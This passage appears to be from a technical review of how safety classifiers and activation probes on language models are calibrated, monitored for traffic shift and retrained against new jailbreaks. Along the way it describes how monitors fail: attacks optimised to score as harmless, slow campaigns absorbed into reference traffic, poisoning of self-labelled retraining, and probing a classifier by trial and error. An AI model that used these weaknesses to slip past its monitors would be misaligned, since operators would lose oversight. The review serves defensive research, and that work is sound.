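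The minimum size is easy to work out. Put the threshold at the highest of m harmless scores. The true false-positive rate exceeds a target α only if all m scores happened to miss the top α of the distribution, and the probability of that is (1 − α)^m. Keeping this probability below δ requires

m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

Gao (2026) points out in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that when α and δ are both 5%, the minimum m is 59 harmless examples. By the same formula, a target of 0.1% needs about 3,000 and a target of 0.01% about 30,000. With fewer examples than the minimum, no threshold can meet the guarantee. In one of Gao's tests, on agents that operate a web browser, only 23 independent harmless examples were available for calibration, so the procedure set no threshold and the monitor never fired. Gao rightly does not count this as a false-positive rate of zero.

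In another of Gao's tests, exchangeability failed and false alarms exceeded the intended limit. The test used probes on an agent that might obey malicious instructions planted in the material it reads. Gao set thresholds on 100 harmless cases so that at most 10% would raise a false alarm, with 95% confidence. On 75 new harmless cases, the main detectors had false alarm rates of 18.7% to 20.0%. If the new cases had resembled the old ones, there would have been about a 0.2% chance of a result this bad. The model and code were the same, but the users' tasks were different.

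A case in that test consisted of ten attempts at the same task, and an alarm on any harmless attempt counted as a false alarm. If a monitor has a 5% false-positive rate on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten harmless attempts is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. An operator who stops a whole task at the first alarm should therefore calibrate on whole tasks.

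### Noticing that the traffic has changed

Operators seldom learn quickly which of a classifier's decisions were wrong, but they always have its scores. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested whether a change in traffic can be detected from the scores alone. The study used two small text classifiers, DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, and two built on large language models, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. Each simulated stream began with 500 harmless prompts and continued with 300 from a changed source, most of them harmful. Combining five kinds of change, four classifiers, two window sizes and 20 random seeds gave 800 streams.

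The main detector uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, which compares the latest w scores with a fixed reference set:

D = max over x of |F_recent(x) − F_reference(x)|,

where F(x) is the share of scores at or below x. If 95% of the reference scores are at or below 0.2 but only 60% of the recent ones are, D is at least 0.35. The detector raises an alarm when D exceeds a limit. Textbook limits assume a single test, whereas this detector runs a new one at every prompt on a window that overlaps the last. Leong therefore ran 50 streams without any change, noted the highest D in each, and set the limit at the 97th percentile of those 50 values.

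All 800 changed streams raised an alarm. For 68 streams the alarm came before the change, and for 45 streams a paired stream with no change also raised one. Seven streams were in both groups. Leong excludes both groups and counts the remaining 694 streams, or 86.8%, as valid detections. The average delay was 39.7 prompts with a window of 100 scores and 45.6 prompts with a window of 200. Leong re-ran every stream in October 2026 after correcting two coding errors, and the detection rate changed by 0.2 percentage points.

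The table gives the average delay in prompts for four kinds of change, and the share of unchanged streams that raised an alarm.

| Classifier | Paraphrased harmful prompts | Mixed-language prompts | Known jailbreaks | Machine-optimised attacks | Alarms on unchanged streams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 28.4 | 32.2 | 23.5 | 36.5 | 9.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 34.6 | 33.2 | 24.8 | 25.3 | 2.0% |
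| Llama Guard 3 | 69.6 | 93.9 | 42.4 | 27.9 | 3.0% |
| ShieldGemma | 85.6 | 83.3 | 27.6 | 27.7 | 8.0% |

It omits the fifth change, harmful passages inside long harmless texts, because the software cut every text to 1,000 characters, which removed the whole harmful passage in two thirds of these cases. The two larger classifiers registered paraphrases slowly and optimised attacks quickly, while DeBERTa showed the opposite pattern. A single monitoring set-up for all four would therefore be too slow for some combinations of classifier and change. The false-alarm figures are less reliable than they appear because the streams used to set the limits shared prompts with the streams used to test them.

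These delays apply to an abrupt and complete switch from harmless to mostly harmful traffic. When Leong instead mixed a steady share of changed prompts into ordinary traffic, the KS detector caught 80% of cases only once that share reached 20%. CUSUM, a method that adds up small deviations over time, did so at 4%, after about 930 prompts. On the invented service, even a tenfold increase in harmful exchanges would bring them to only 0.1% of traffic. Score monitoring can detect a new population of users or a broken release, but a few determined attackers would barely change the distribution of scores.

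#### A running bet against "no change"

The KS limits have to be tuned for each classifier. Leong's alternative, the scan martingale, needs no such tuning. It converts each new score into a p-value, which is small when the score is unusually high or low compared with 500 stored harmless scores. It then updates a running total W, which starts at 1:

W_new = W_old · κ · p^(κ − 1), with κ = 0.3.

If the traffic has not changed, p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the average multiplier is 1, as in a series of fair bets. An unremarkable score with p = 0.5 roughly halves the total. The smallest p that 500 stored scores allow is about 0.004, which multiplies the total by about 14. If the traffic stays the same, the probability that the total ever reaches 1/α is at most α, a result known as Ville's inequality. A large total is therefore evidence that the traffic has changed.

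A single total would shrink towards zero during a long quiet period and then react slowly. Leong starts a new total at every prompt, keeps the latest 50, and raises an alarm when any of them reaches 50/α. At α = 5% this threshold is 1,000, which three of the most extreme scores in a row are enough to reach.

For each classifier, the method raised an alarm on between 0.0% and 1.0% of 200 unchanged streams, although Leong drew those streams from the same 500 stored scores. The mathematical bound covers only the first 50 prompts and depends on a step that Leong does not prove for repeated use of one reference set. The method is also less sensitive than the KS detector, detecting 13% of cases compared with 97% when 20% of Llama Guard's traffic was changed.

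Both detectors assume that harmless traffic stays exchangeable with the stored sample, but ordinary use constantly breaks that assumption because messages arrive in conversations and topics come in bursts. When Leong replaced uniform harmless prompts with a mixture that included code, creative writing and longer conversations, the KS detector's false-alarm rate on DeBERTa rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the threshold on representative traffic lowered it to 2.6%. Leong recommends continually updating the reference set with recent traffic and treating alarms as a reason to investigate, not to block automatically. However, a reference set updated this way will gradually absorb a slow attack along with the harmless drift.

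#### Adapting after the alarm

After an alarm, an operator may want to adjust decisions before anyone has labelled the new traffic or retrained the classifier. Leong's conformal step gives each item a set of labels that it cannot rule out, and abstains unless the set contains exactly one label. Since all the calibration examples are harmless, the step uses a single cut-off q, close to the 90th percentile of their scores. The set includes "harmless" if the item's score is at most q, and "harmful" if the score is at least 1 − q. Coverage is the share of items whose true label is in the set, and the target is 90%.

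After an alarm, the procedure gives more weight to stored examples that resemble the new traffic and recalculates q as a weighted percentile. It sets the weights by fitting a small model to distinguish old examples from new ones using the classifier's internal representations. Stored examples that resemble the new traffic get weights of up to 10, and the rest get weights as low as 0.1. In theory, this restores the lost coverage if the weights are accurate. The table shows the results.

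| Classifier | Before any change | Paraphrases, old cut-off | Paraphrases, reweighted | Optimised attacks, old cut-off | Optimised attacks, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91.0% | 39.5% | 78.5% | 58.5% | 60.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 88.0% | 36.5% | 37.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 89.0% | 17.5% | 19.0% | 63.0% | 73.0% |
| ShieldGemma | 91.5% | 19.0% | 19.5% | 47.0% | 53.0% |

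The reweighting had a substantial effect only for DeBERTa on paraphrases. For the other three classifiers, the small model separated old examples from new ones perfectly, because each representation has hundreds or thousands of dimensions and there were only a few hundred examples. Every stored example then received the same minimum weight, so the reweighting had no effect. The procedure gave no sign that it had failed. Compressing the representations to 32 dimensions beforehand raised coverage on known jailbreaks from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. Leong did not measure how compression affected coverage for other kinds of change.

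Even the successful results are hard to judge. If q rises above 0.5, every item with a score between 1 − q and q gets both labels and counts as covered, although the system has not chosen between them. Leong did not measure how often this happened. DeBERTa's coverage on known jailbreaks rose to 98.5%, well above its level before the change, but this could mean that many more items went undecided. The test also compared harmless stored examples with entirely harmful new ones, so it cannot separate the effect of a change in wording from the effect of a change in the proportion of harmful items. None of these figures is a false-positive rate or a recall, and an operator could not use them to predict how many users a new threshold would block.

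#### An attack that leaves the scores alone

An attack that evades a classifier gets a low score from it, so a monitor on that classifier's scores will usually miss it. Leong took 22 optimised attacks that had got past DeBERTa and streamed them through the monitors in 40 runs. The monitor on DeBERTa's scores missed the attack in 38 runs, because the attacks scored about 0.01, like harmless prompts. The same attacks raised Llama Guard's average score from 0.05 to 0.78, and the monitor on Llama Guard's scores raised an alarm in 14 runs. The sample is small, and the 40 runs reuse the same 22 prompts.

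Comparing two classifiers' scores on each item works better than watching the distribution of one classifier's scores. Of 49 prompts that DeBERTa let through after an attack, disagreement with Llama Guard exposed 37. The comparison worked less well against an attacker who optimised against both classifiers at once. In a separate experiment with two versions of DeBERTa, such an attacker got 6 of 13 prompts past both.

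### New scores after retraining

Retraining on new attacks changes the classifier's scores even if traffic stays the same. Berlin designed his map from raw scores to false-positive rates for companies that retrain constantly. He fits it on harmless traffic alone, which is all the false-positive rate depends on. Harmless traffic is plentiful and changes more slowly than attacks, which can't all be listed in advance.

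The method starts by scoring n harmless items with the new model and sorting the scores. About k of the n items reach the k-th highest score, so using that score as the threshold gives an estimated false-positive rate of about k/n. Berlin uses (k − 0.3175)/(n + 0.365) instead, because k/n is slightly too high for thresholds taken from the sample itself. A curve through these pairs of thresholds and rates gives the raw threshold for any desired rate.

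He then sets a scale that stays the same across releases. A false-positive rate of 10% corresponds to a calibrated score of 0.1, 1% to 0.3, 0.1% to 0.5, 0.01% to 0.7 and 0.001% to 0.85. Combining the curve with this scale gives a second curve that converts raw scores to calibrated ones, which ships with the model in a file of under 200 kilobytes. Customers can keep their thresholds when the raw scores change because the file maps the new scores to the same scale.

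Raw scores can map very unevenly to false-positive rates. In Berlin's test, a raw score of 0.0207 corresponded to a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and reducing that rate to 0.01% required a score of 0.9993. Someone choosing thresholds by eye would probably not have guessed that nearly the whole scale lay between those two rates.

Berlin fitted the map on 59,706 legitimate credit-card transactions and checked it on another 139,315. For target rates from 10% down to 0.1%, the measured rates were within 2.3% of the target in relative terms. At a target of 0.01%, the relative error was 7.2%, but that figure is based on 13 transactions, and one more would have reduced it to 0.5%. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 0.005% to 0.016%, so the true rate could match the target or differ from it by half.

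The data concern fraud, not AI safety, and the test used one version of one detector. Berlin did not retrain the detector to check whether the calibrated thresholds still held. The design implies that they would, as long as harmless traffic at the next release resembles the sample used to fit the map.

#### Why low rates need so many examples

A false-positive rate of 0.01% is hard to estimate because so few harmless items reach the threshold. If the true false-positive rate at a threshold is p, about np of n harmless items will score at or above it. For small p, this count typically varies by about √(np), so the relative error of the estimated rate is about 1/√(np).

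With a million harmless samples and a rate of 0.01%, np is 100 and the typical relative error is 10%. The usual 95% range is twice as wide, so the estimate would mostly fall between 0.008% and 0.012%. With 10,000 samples, np is 1. There is then a 37% chance of seeing no exceedances at all, which suggests a rate of zero, and an 8% chance of seeing three or more, which suggests a rate at least three times too high. Berlin turns this into a planning rule: for a 95% range of ±r around a target p,

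n ≈ 4 / (r²p).

For a target of 0.01%, a sampling range of ±10% requires four million harmless samples. For a target of 0.1%, a range of ±25% requires 64,000. With 50,000 samples and a target of 0.1%, his correction to k/n shifts the estimate by only about 0.6%, while the sampling range is about ±28%.

The hypothetical service would collect a million exchanges in a day. A service with 10,000 exchanges a day would need more than three months, and its traffic may have changed by then. Messages from the same conversation also resemble each other, so they provide less information than the same number of independent messages.

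The sample also has to be harmless, and at very low target rates even a little contamination matters. A million unchecked exchanges from the invented service include about 100 harmful ones. A 0.01% target allows 100 exchanges in the sample to score above the threshold. If 50 of those are harmful, the new threshold will flag only 0.005% of harmless exchanges and miss more attacks than the operator intended. A burst of blatant attacks during the sampling period would push the threshold up in the same way. Reviewers can prevent this by checking the highest-scoring exchanges before the threshold is set, which at 0.01% means reading a few hundred.

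#### When the monitored model changes

A probe reads another model's activations, so updating that model can change the probe's scores even if the probe stays the same. In the cases that Shire and Kim studied, the probe still ranked inputs well after the update, so a new threshold was enough. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) found many cases where a new threshold was not enough. Duan froze probes for four tasks, such as spotting harmful requests or personal data, and tested them after twelve kinds of routine update to two open models. Storing the model's weights at lower precision did little damage. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further for a particular purpose, lowered the probes' AUROC by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases.

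Across all the updates, the harmful-request probe's recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell by a median of ten percentage points. Resetting the threshold cannot recover this loss, because holding the false-positive rate at 1% already involves resetting it. Duan's repair runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and fits a map from the new activations to the old ones. It worked in all 111 cases that needed repair, by the lenient standard that the probe regain half of the lost AUROC or return to 0.70. The operator doesn't have to collect labels, but does have to keep a copy of the old model or its activations.

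Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, conclude more harshly that companies must retrain such classifiers at every model update. When they added artificial noise to a model's internal representations, a frozen toxicity classifier's AUROC fell from about 0.85 to 0.50, no better than guessing. Its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, so monitoring confidence alone would have shown little wrong. The noise was probably far larger than the shift of about one degree that they report, because by their formula, a standard deviation of 0.02 in each of 896 dimensions adds up to about 60% of the representation's length. They acknowledge that real updates may behave differently, and Duan's results suggest that most do much less damage, but average confidence is still an unreliable way to detect that damage.

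### Calibrated probabilities are a different goal

In most of the machine-learning literature, a classifier is "calibrated" if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that predictions made with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by the number of predictions in the bin.

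Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, measured the calibration of nine safety classifiers on twelve test sets. Most of the models were overconfident. Even the best had an average calibration error of 14.4% on requests and 11.4% on answers. Attacks made calibration worse. On one set of jailbreaks, WildGuard classified requests very well but had a calibration error of 34.9%.

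The standard remedy is temperature scaling. It divides the log-odds z of each prediction by a constant T, so that the new probability is

p′ = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T)).

With T = 9, a confidence of 99% becomes about 62%. Liu and colleagues chose T on one small test set and applied it to the others. The gains were modest. WildGuard's average error on requests fell from 14.4% to 14.0%, and for one model the error on answers rose. Liu and colleagues also tried contextual calibration, which feeds the classifier an empty input to measure its bias and corrects for it. This lowered the error on requests for most models but raised WildGuard's to 24.1%.

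Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, got much larger gains with six general-purpose models used as moderators. One temperature per model reduced the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Hu chose the temperature on half of a pool of examples and tested it on the other half, which may explain much of the difference from the earlier study. The false-positive and miss rates did not change, because dividing the log-odds by a positive constant never moves a prediction across the 50% line. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, wrongly flagged 85% of harmless items both before and after the correction.

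A calibrated probability also depends on the base rate of the data used to calibrate it. Suppose a score means a 90% chance of harm, or odds of 9 to 1, on a test set that is half harmful, as Hu's is. On the invented service, where the prior odds of harm are 1 to 9,999, the same score means odds of 9 to 9,999, or a probability of about 0.09%. An operator who blocked everything above "90%" would block many items that are almost certainly harmless. A threshold set by false-positive rate avoids this problem.

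Probabilities are still useful for deciding which cases to send to a reviewer, or for weighing the consequences of an error on a single item. Newer classifiers are more accurate, but their probabilities can still be unreliable. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, among the strongest classifiers in its comparison, gave less reliable confidence estimates than a lesser-known design that models harmful and harmless text separately. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) found that training classifiers to give the same verdict on reworded text improved their calibration about as much as temperature scaling did.

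Some classifiers leave little room to adjust the threshold. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examined one that reasons in writing before it gives a verdict, and found that 99.8% of its scores were practically 0 or 1. A threshold cannot separate items with the same score, so an operator who wants fewer false positives has almost no settings to choose from. The classifier kept only about a tenth of its recall when held to a false-positive rate of 1%.

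## Experiments in retraining on newly found attacks

When a classifier gives an attack a score similar to that of harmless traffic, the operator has to retrain the classifier. Red teamers usually supply only a few successful attacks, but the operator wants to stop all others that could be built the same way, so the value of retraining depends on how far it generalises from those examples. In experiments since 2024, retrained classifiers have caught nearly all new attacks that reuse a known technique and most that modify one, but they have done much worse on techniques unlike any in the training data.

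### Multiplying one example into a thousand

People had publicly broken even strong defences within hours of their release, so in *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed accepting that some attacks get through and blocking each new kind soon after the operator sees it. They tested this with six published attack strategies against three language models, each screened by the input classifier Llama Guard 2.

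One example is too little to train on, so the researchers generated variants of it. They gave a language model one successful attack and a different harmful request. The model summarised the attack's strategy, then wrote a new prompt that applied it to the new request. They repeated this 1,000 times for each strategy, spreading the attempts over many harmful requests. Because the variants share a technique but differ in topic, training on them pushes the classifier to learn the technique.

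Peng and colleagues compared five ways of using the results:

- Guard fine-tuning retrains the input classifier on the observed attacks, their synthetic variants and an equal number of harmless prompts.
- Regex uses a language model to write text patterns that match the attacks, and blocks any prompt that fits one of them.
- Embedding turns each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and fits a simple statistical classifier to those numbers.
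- Guard few-shot leaves the classifier's parameters alone but shows it the five most similar known attacks each time it judges a prompt.
- Defence prompt appends a short reminder of the main model's principles to the user's prompt.

Guard fine-tuning, the only method that retrains the existing classifier, worked best. With one observed example per strategy, it cut the success rate of new attacks using the same strategies by 99.6% on average. For attacks that modified the strategies, for instance by adding a second disguise to the first, the cut was 93.6%, which left 16 times as much of the original success rate. Regex also reduced the success rate of familiar attacks more than fifteenfold, but it lost far more of its effect on modified ones than fine-tuning did, as expected, since its patterns match wording.

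Much of the improvement came from training on many variants of each example. When Peng and colleagues fine-tuned the guard on repeated copies of the single examples, about 12% of attacks still succeeded, averaged over familiar and modified ones. With 1,000 attempts at writing variants for each strategy, about 1.3% did. Using the strongest language model to write the variants instead of the weakest reduced the remaining successes by about 40%, though not every increase in capability helped.

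The fine-tuned guard refused only slightly more harmless prompts than before, because the researchers had reset its threshold to keep the old refusal rate. So fewer attacks got through because the guard ranked them above harmless prompts more reliably, not because the threshold was stricter. Part of the improvement may be specific to the test, however, because the harmless prompts for training and testing came from the same public collection of chatbot conversations. Llama Guard 2 had probably never seen that collection, so the fine-tuned guard may partly have learned to recognise prompts from it.

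The approach also assumes that the operator discovers successful attacks, and that a few successes do little damage in the meantime. The second assumption is poor if a single answer could help someone build a weapon. The modified attacks were fixed in advance, and nobody studied the retrained guard to find a way around it.

### Nine months of attacks and six rounds in production

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) followed attacks over a longer period, assembling 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of attacks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Retraining it every week raised its recall over the whole period from 95.8% to 99.7%, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

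The weekly retraining needed no new human labels. Each week's detector labelled the next week's prompts, and the next detector was trained on those labels as if they were correct. This worked as well as having people label every prompt, because attacks changed so slowly that the previous detector still recognised nearly all of them. The dataset probably makes the change in attacks look smoother than it was. Piet and colleagues reconstructed about 3,000 of the attacks by sampling from 76 templates according to their popularity on a website, so the same templates recur from week to week with different harmful questions.

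Self-labelling was much less effective with a weak start. When people labelled only the first week instead of the first month, and the detector retrained monthly, it caught 95.6% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 0.3%. Without any retraining it caught 95.5%. Monthly updates were frequent enough when the initial month was fully labelled, so an interval that suits one detector may be too long for another. (*GuardrailAgent* (2026), a design that keeps a store of known attacks, leaves the choice between weekly and monthly updates to the user.)

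Piet and colleagues tested the self-trained detector on two kinds of machine-optimised attack that were absent from the data. It caught only 14% and 10% of the attacks that had drawn a harmful answer. A separate monitor, which checks whether a suspicious prompt's wording also unlocks other harmful requests, caught 79% and 51%. This monitor is too slow to run on every prompt and made more mistakes on familiar attacks, but it could find examples for retraining.

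The Chinese security company Sangfor has retrained a guard on attacks from live customer traffic. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes six rounds of this retraining from April to June 2026. Three dealt with disguised attacks and three with harmful topics that the guard had never learned. In each round, staff confirmed the threat and supplied at least 30 examples, and language models turned these into about 4,000 training items, half of them harmless. A round took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the company's older manual process.

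The table lists the guard's F1 score on each threat, in the order of the rounds. F1 is 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall), scaled here to a maximum of 100.

| Threat | Original guard | Just before its own round | Just after its own round | After all six rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archaic language | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| False territorial claims | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
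| Physically dangerous misinformation | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| Symbolic notation | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

Training on other threats raised the guard's score on a given threat by 3 to 11 points, while the retraining round for that threat raised it by 11 to 74. Learning carried over better between attacks that used the same disguise. The final guard scored 92 to 97 on three sets of attacks that Ming and colleagues had reproduced from academic papers and kept out of training. The table somewhat understates generalisation, because a threat that earlier rounds had already covered would not have got past the guard and triggered its own round.

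Over the same months, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on the fifteenth, an attack in a language with little training text, and staff took over. The models that write the synthetic examples are weak in such languages, so generating more examples helps least in the languages the guard has probably also seen least.

### An update that has to pass a gate

An operator who retrains repeatedly needs a signal that an update is due and a test that the update must pass. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) added both to existing safety classifiers. They fitted two small probes to a classifier's activations. One estimates the chance that a "safe" verdict is wrong, the other the chance that an "unsafe" verdict is wrong, and the system reverses any verdict that is more likely wrong than right. Across three classifiers and two datasets, this caught 29%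 to 81% of the harmful items that the classifiers had missed. The share of harmless items blocked fell in three of the six combinations and rose by up to 7 percentage points in the other three.

The probes also drive a maintenance loop:

1. The system counts the verdicts with a high estimated chance of error. A sustained rise above the normal rate raises an alarm, without anyone labelling anything.
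2. At the alarm, the system records the current mixture of old and new traffic. All later samples follow that mixture, so the update will suit the traffic that is actually arriving.
3. A person or a language model labels 300 sampled items according to the operator's policy. Some go into a training set, which fits new probes, and the others into a calibration set, which fixes how the probes' raw scores translate into probabilities.
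4. The new probes then judge 300 further labelled items that played no part in fitting them. The operator accepts the update only if recall is at most 5 percentage points below its level before the traffic changed, and the share of harmless items blocked is at most 5 points above.
5. If the update fails, the operator labels another 300 items and tries again, up to four times in all. After that, the operator fine-tunes the classifier itself.

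An accepted update also resets the monitor's reference rates, much as an operator resets a threshold after a new release.

#### How soon the alarm came

Sandoval and Topcu tested the alarm on Llama Guard 3 with ten simulated attack campaigns. Each campaign used one category of harm, such as fraud or disinformation, that they had kept out of the probes' training. After 2,000 ordinary items, the campaign's share of traffic rose steadily from zero to a cap of 30% over the next 19,000 items. The alarm went off for all ten campaigns in all ten runs before the share reached the cap, at a median share of 11.5%.

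By that point in the ramp, about 7,300 items had arrived, about 420 of them from the campaign. This is early enough to notice a large change in use but, as with Leong's score monitors, too late to notice a few determined attackers.

The alarm also went off in 14 of 90 streams with no campaign. A simpler monitor that compared distributions of the classifier's ordinary scores, like the main detector in Leong's study, also caught all 100 runs. It needed a slightly higher share, 13.4%, but raised no false alarms in the 90 clean streams. The probes are therefore hard to justify for the alarm alone, but the operator can update them without changing the classifier.

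#### How well the repair worked

An update passed the gate in 79 of the 100 runs, 64 of them at the first attempt. The median number of labels used was 600, including the 300 for the gate. When Sandoval and Topcu removed the limit on labels, 87 runs passed. The other 13 failed even with every suitable item in the dataset.

These numbers overstate how well the repair worked, because an update can pass the gate by staying close to the old standard, even if it improves nothing. Only 44 of the 79 accepted updates had higher recall than the probes they replaced, and the median change was 1.4 percentage points. The gate is also imprecise, since with 300 items the standard error of recall was 3 to 7 points, about as large as the tolerance. At a standard error of 5 points, an update whose true recall had fallen by 10 points would still pass about one time in six. Halving the standard error would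 take four times as many labels.

Sandoval and Topcu tried the last resort, fine-tuning the classifier, on one of the failed runs, using five random seeds. Recall rose by about 6 points, but four of the five resulting versions blocked too many harmless items. After newly fitted probes were added, all five met the limits on a large test set, and four met them on a fresh 300-item gate.

Repeated campaigns showed that updated reference traffic can absorb attacks. After each accepted repair, the campaign became part of the reference traffic, and in the longest series attack material eventually made up more than half of it. Two of the five series ended when a new campaign raised no alarm because it no longer stood out from the reference traffic. Without an alarm, nothing is labelled, so the operator would not learn whether the new traffic was getting through.

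The results concern unfamiliar harmful topics, and nobody in any of the campaigns tried to evade the classifier. Handling unfamiliar topics is easier than stopping attackers who disguise a request and change the disguise after a repair.

### How retraining goes wrong

A gate stops a bad update only if the test items expose the fault, and some faults affect the training and test items alike.

#### Learning the wrong feature

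A retrained classifier may learn features that merely accompany the attacks in its training data. Dingeto and Leeney (2026), in *AgentRedBench*, faced this risk when they trained a small guard for AI agents that read e-mail, calendars and customer records, where outsiders can plant instructions. Their examples came from recorded test runs. Labelling every item from an attacked run as an attack is easy, but many of those items contain no planted instruction. A classifier trained on those labels can do well by recognising which service an item came from or how its data is laid out.

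Dingeto and Leeney therefore marked an item as an attack only if it came from a service that the attacker had tampered with and also contained the planted material. Harmless examples can create a shortcut too. If they all come from a generator while the attacks come from realistic runs, the classifier can learn to tell the two sources apart. They mixed synthetic harmless items with records from ordinary agent runs and tested on each kind separately. The guard flagged one of 404 synthetic items and none of 110 realistic ones. With only 110 realistic items, the true rate for that kind could be as high as 2.7%.

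Even so, the guard had partly learned to recognize the style of the language models that wrote its training examples. It caught 99.2% of attacks on four services that were not in its training data, but the same models had written those attacks. On attacks written by two models from other companies, recall fell to 85.5% and 90.0%. Using one model to generate many variants of an attack carries the same risk, because the variants share that model's style. This is one reason Sangfor's system uses three models from different developers.

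#### Forgetting

Training a classifier further on new attacks alone changes parameters it relied on to catch old ones. Ming and colleagues avoid this by restarting from the untrained base model each round and training it on the examples retained from all rounds so far. A new version goes into service only if its F1 score is at least 95 on the new threat and has fallen by no more than 5 points on any earlier one. The last column of the table suggests that this retraining works, since the F1 score on each threat fell by at most 0.6 points between the round that introduced it and the final round.

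The training set grows with each round of retraining. To slow this growth, Sangfor's system keeps every new example that the current guard misclassifies or is uncertain about, but only some of the easy ones. Dropping all the easy ones lowered recall in the gambling round from 98.9% to 89.9% and raised the false-positive rate from 1.5% to 8.8%.

#### Blocking harmless lookalikes

If every training example in an unusual style is harmful, the classifier learns to treat the style itself as harmful. Sangfor's original guard caught 97.4% of harmful role-play prompts but also flagged 66.9% of harmless ones. The retrained version caught slightly more of the harmful prompts and flagged 1.7% of the harmless ones. The system had applied the same disguise to harmless requests, so the style no longer predicted the label. For new topics, it wrote harmless requests about the same subject, such as requests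 for advice on avoiding gambling. *DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also pairs harmful and harmless prompts in the same disguises when it retrains a guard on attacks against that guard's current version.

These harmless pairs probably matter more than the number of attacks. If every training example in a given style is an attack, the guard can reach excellent recall on the test set and still block harmless prompts written in that style. The operator will find out only after ordinary users start to complain.

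#### Wrong labels

Some synthetic attacks are harmless. In one of two failures that Peng and colleagues show, a prompt meant to request bomb instructions instead asked how to build a device that warns a community of an emergency. A classifier trained to treat this prompt as an attack learns to block a reasonable question. Asking a language model whether each example is harmful doesn't fully solve the problem. According to Ming and colleagues, a general-purpose model used as a judge tends to give the same verdict to a betting guide and a warning against gambling, because they share most of their wording. Their system derives specific rules for each threat from a boundary that staff have drawn.

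Existing datasets also need checking. Piet and colleagues kept about a third of the 2,674 prompts that one public collection had labelled as jailbreaks. Many of the rejected prompts were role-plays that served a single purpose, and some were harmless. They also found 54 jailbreaks in the conversations they had planned to use as harmless examples.

Wrong labels can also build up when a classifier labels its own training data. To save computing, Piet and colleagues retrained their detector only on the half of the data it was least certain about. Its recall at a 1% false-positive rate was 97.8%, slightly below the 98.0% of a detector that was never retrained. Uncertain items were useful to Markov and colleagues at OpenAI because people labelled them, but a detector that labels its own data is most likely to mislabel the items it is least certain about.

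An attacker could exploit automatic retraining by sending misleading examples, which is known as poisoning. Sangfor has a person confirm each new threat, partly to make poisoning harder.

### The repeated game

All these experiments changed the classifier but kept the test attacks the same. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) used spam filters to work out what happens when the attacker responds. Their filter gives each word a weight, positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail. It blocks a message if the weights of its words add up to more than a threshold.

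A spammer can turn a message x into x′ at a cost W(x, x′), and gains an amount G if the message gets through instead of being blocked. The best strategy is to find the cheapest change that brings the total below the threshold, and to make it only if

W(x, x′) < G.

In the experiments G was 20 and adding an innocent word cost 1, so the spammer could afford about 20 extra words. The filter can prepare for this. When a message x′ arrives, it considers every original message that the spammer would have turned into x′ and adds up their probabilities:

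P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), over all x that the spammer would send as x′.

A message that looks innocent only because of a few convenient words then counts as probable spam.

Dalvi and colleagues compared an ordinary spam filter with one designed to anticipate a spammer's changes, using 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones. Before the spammer made any changes, the ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages and blocked two legitimate ones. When the spammer added words, it missed all 481, while the second filter missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the second filter missed 164.

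They then had the spammer and the filter take turns adapting. After each round, a new filter was trained on the altered messages and the previous filter's classifications, and the spammer responded to the new filter. The game never stabilised, and the filter's performance alternated between two levels. The spammer's favourite innocent words became common in spam, so the next filter stopped treating them as innocent. The spammer then dropped those words, so the following filter treated them as innocent again, and the spammer went back to using them.

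This cycle is a form of forgetting, since each filter was trained only on the latest round. A filter trained on all past rounds, as Sangfor's guard is, should not repeat it. The oscillation is therefore weak evidence that language-model classifiers will cycle in the same way. The more general prediction is that attackers will move to whichever evasion is easiest after the repair. The condition W < G also implies that a repair can succeed without catching everything, if the easiest remaining evasion takes more effort than the answer is worth to the attacker.

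The game is less useful for predicting how quickly attackers will find that evasion, because Dalvi and colleagues assume that each side knows the other's costs and that the spammer knows the filter's weights. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called perfect knowledge of the classifier unrealistic and studied how an attacker can learn enough about it to evade it. They found efficient ways to do this against simple filters that add up weights. A language-model classifier has no short list of word weights to recover, but an attacker who can see when it blocks a request can still learn about it by trial and error.

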